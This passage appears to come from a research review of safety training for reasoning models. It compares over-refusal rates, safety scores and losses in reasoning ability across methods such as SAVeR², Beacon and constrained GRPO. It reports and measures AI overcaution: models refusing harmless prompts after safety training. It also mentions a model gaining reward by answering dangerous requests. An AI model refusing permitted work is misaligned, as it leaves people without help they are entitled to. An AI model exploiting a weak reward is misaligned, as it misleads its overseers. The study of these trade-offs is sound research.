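Some safety training has made reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refuse far more often. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained several of these models with GRPO, using rewards for recognising harmful requests, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful advice. It measured false refusals on XSTest and two similar collections, OKTest and FalseReject. The safety column below averages the share of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT. All rows are for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and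 SafeChain and STAR-1 are sets of safety examples for fine-tuning.

| Safety training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

Harmless prompts were added to the training data, and the model was rewarded for recognising them as harmless and answering them well. This more than halved the average rate of false refusals but lowered safety by three points. The model still refused harmless prompts far more often than before safety training, even on FalseReject, which was also the source of the harmless training prompts.

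Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report almost no over-refusal. Their method, Beacon, uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts and applies the KL penalty only to harmless ones. The policy can therefore change a lot on harmful prompts but must stay close to its original behaviour on harmless ones. For harmful prompts, Beacon also trains on a written safe response, because a group of equally unsafe responses gives GRPO no safety signal.

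On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon left them at 0.4%. GRPO cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 49.7% to 12.4%, and Beacon cut them to 3.1%. GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts.

These figures don't transfer easily between studies. Sun and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with STAR-1 training refused 30% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Chen and colleagues found 2.4%. On StrongREJECT, about 1% of responses were unsafe in Sun's study and 48% in Chen's. Differences in training or judging must explain these gaps, and a low refusal rate means little when the model still answers about half of the dangerous requests.

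### A limit on refusals

A developer can also treat over-refusal as a second constraint, with its own limit and multiplier. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tried this on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Han set limits of 10% on harmful responses to harmful prompts and 10% on refusals of harmless prompts. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model supplied the scores.

The scoring model overestimated refusals so much that the limit on them was impossible to meet. On a sample of responses to harmless prompts, its average probability of refusal was 18%, but only 2% of the responses were refusals. If a scoring model overestimates a rate by b and the limit is ε, training settles where the true rate is ε − b. Here the limit was 10% and the overestimate was 16 percentage points, so the true rate would have had to be −6%, and the multiplier for refusals kept rising. Training pushed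 the model to refuse less, even though it already refused very little, and this kept harm high.

Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses, which reduced the errors in both averages to about one percentage point. He used the corrected scores for the penalties and multipliers but kept the original ones in the main reward, where small differences between responses still help the model learn. The results below are averages over three runs. An independent language model judged responses to about 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

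| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Both limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Both limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The correction nearly halved harm compared with ordinary GRPO, but led to about three more refusals per 100 harmless prompts. Han also reports at most 2% over-refusal on a larger set of 400 prompts, and no change on a general test of image understanding. With the corrected scores, the multiplier for refusals stayed near zero, which means the limit on refusals wasn't restricting the policy. With the original scores, the multiplier averaged 2.4, so anyone using it to measure the trade-off would have badly misjudged it.

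The experiment also fills a gap left by Girgis and colleagues, who didn't test Constrained GRPO on harmful text. The three runs with corrected scores normalised the reward and penalty separately, as Constrained GRPO does. When Han combined them before normalising, the multiplier rose, but 10.2% of responses were harmful, slightly more than with no limits.

In another test, with a scoring model that needed less correction, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harm gave measured rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Stricter limits led to lower rates, but the limits applied to training prompts, and the 5% limit didn't hold on new prompts.

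### The safety tax

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as the general performance a model loses when fine-tuned on safety data, and calls this loss inevitable. The idea is older than reasoning models. Lin and colleagues, whom the survey credits with the first comprehensive study, found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

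In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning by fine-tuning models for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. Every response in their own dataset, DirectRefusal, has the same short thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses have long chains of thought. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on a smaller model and tried rewriting the examples.

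The table gives average scores on reasoning tests. Each study used a different mix of tests, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% |
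| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | DirectRefusal | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek 8B | GRPO | 67.7% | 63.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek 8B | Beacon | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | GRPO | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5% | 64.8% |

With DirectRefusal, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell below the 40.8% it had achieved before reasoning training, while its share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score less but left 30.8% of answers harmful.

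When Huang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model of the same size on SafeChain, it lost only one point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suspected the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the style was already familiar. However, harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the loss may also have been small because the training changed the model so little.

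To test whether unfamiliar style explains the loss in reasoning, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. This recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning score lost to DirectRefusal, while average safety fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. For the STAR-1 examples, rewriting raised the reasoning score by just 3.4 points, so unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. Ten examples were also enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that much of the usual training further reduces reasoning without adding much safety.

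The reasoning tests allowed at most 5,000 tokens for the chain of thought and the answer together. Before safety training, the reasoning model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The limit may have cut many answers short. If so, part of the change measured after safety training reflects the length of the reasoning rather than its quality.

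A reasoning score alone doesn't measure how much usefulness a model loses. In Chen and colleagues' results, DirectRefusal hardly affected Qwen3-4B's reasoning, but the model then refused 32% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Some apparent gains may also be misleading. For Qwen3-8B, even DirectRefusal raised the GPQA score from 50.7% to 59.4%. It seems unlikely that training a model to refuse would teach it science, so the starting score may have been too low.

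SAVeR² protects reasoning by changing the safety update. Let g_s be the gradient that improves safety and g_r the one that improves reasoning. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would make reasoning worse, and SAVeR² replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r.

Suppose the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−1, 2). Removing the part of g_s that opposes g_r leaves (0, 2), the part that doesn't affect reasoning. This removal is also a constraint, but it protects reasoning instead of limiting harm. It rules out damage to reasoning only for very small updates, and larger updates can still cause some.

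When Sun and colleagues left out this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, or about 12 problems. Even with the full method, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% before safety training to 33.7%, which the small change in the average doesn't show. Training also included mathematics and programming problems, which may have offset some of the damage. Training a model on those problems without the safety data would show how much.

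These experiments suggest that much of the safety tax is avoidable. The same models lost much less usefulness when researchers changed the training examples or the way they updated the model, often with little loss of safety. The survey's description of the tax as "inevitable" is therefore too strong. But the evidence for these methods comes from the researchers who proposed them, and independent teams would need to repeat the results.

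### Why studies disagree about helpfulness

Based on the human Elo ratings, Safe RLHF's final model would beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness about 89% of the time. But Peng and colleagues scored a released Safe RLHF model 0.71 reward points below Alpaca-7B, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with that deficit would win only 33% of comparisons.

Part of the difference may arise because an Elo score depends on how often a model wins, while an average reward also depends on how much it wins or loses by. Suppose a model gains 0.3 points on 89 of 100 prompts and loses 9 points on the other 11, perhaps because it now refuses them. It wins 89% of comparisons, but its average reward falls by 0.72.

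The judge matters too. The reward model can give a harmful answer a high score, while GPT-4 seems to take safety into account even when it compares answers overall. In the same table as the −0.71, it preferred the Safe RLHF model's response in 50.8% of comparisons and Alpaca-7B's in only 8.7%. The two judges also ranked the methods differently when Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Change in reward | GPT-4 prefers trained model | GPT-4 prefers starting model |
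|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 40.7% | 30.8% |
| RePO | +0.16 | 65.3% | 9.5% |

SACPO gained the most reward but did worst in the GPT-4 evaluation. It had barely made the model safer, so the model could still earn reward by answering dangerous requests.

These evaluations also used different prompts. Dai and colleagues wrote some of theirs, while Peng and colleagues drew on existing safety datasets. A judge may rate a well-explained refusal of a dangerous prompt as more helpful than a clumsy attempt to comply, but any refusal of a recipe request is a failure. The overall helpfulness score therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

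Even human ratings can disagree. Raters in the SafeDPO study found Safe RLHF far less helpful than the starting model, but that study used a different starting model from the original Safe RLHF study and had raters score responses on a scale instead of comparing them. The original study started from Alpaca-7B, a basic chat model with plenty of room to improve, and a weak starting model makes gains look larger.

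A fair comparison would train every method from the same checkpoint, with the same data and the same number of tuning runs. It would use people or a model that took no part in training as judges, and report results on harmful and harmless prompts separately. It should also compare helpfulness at the same rate of harm. In the three-response example, the same method gives an average reward of 1.07 at a limit of 0 and 0.72 at a limit of −1, so a study that compared one method at the first limit with another at the second could mistake a looser limit for a better algorithm. The safest approach is to run each method at several limits and compare the full curves of helpfulness against harm.

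### Small models and shared judges

Much of the research on constrained RLHF relies on the Safe RLHF preference data, often called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the "Beaver" reward and cost models, all released by Dai and colleagues. Peng and colleagues used both the data and the models, as did several other studies described earlier. This makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but it also means that many results share the same errors. If Pandit and colleagues are right about the cost model's false alarms, a method that learns to avoid the wrongly flagged answers will look safer in every one of these studies that uses the cost model as a judge.

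The models are also small. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of Alpaca-7B, on a subset of the Safe RLHF data. In their version of constrained training, the policy has to do well against the worst multiplier in a given range. They tracked the training objective to check that the algorithm converges. A falling objective doesn't show whether the answers were still useful, and a model this small can't give much useful help to begin with.

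Larger experiments differ from Safe RLHF. Girgis and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had limits on accuracy and format, not on harm, and Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter CGPO model without learning a multiplier. In the largest experiment, Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 training steps, using 1,024 processors.

On a test that also examines the chain of thought, that model's share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its share of responses with sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Sun and colleagues reported no other test of general ability at this size, so we can't tell from this result whether mathematics or programming suffered. They used fixed weights for the safety rewards and set no limit on the rate of harm.

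It isn't clear whether a safety constraint would reduce a larger model's usefulness more or less than a smaller one's. A more capable model may be better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which would reduce avoidable refusals. But it could also give more useful help with dangerous requests, so refusing them would sacrifice more reward. In the SAVeR² results, average scores on general tests changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which shows no clear trend.
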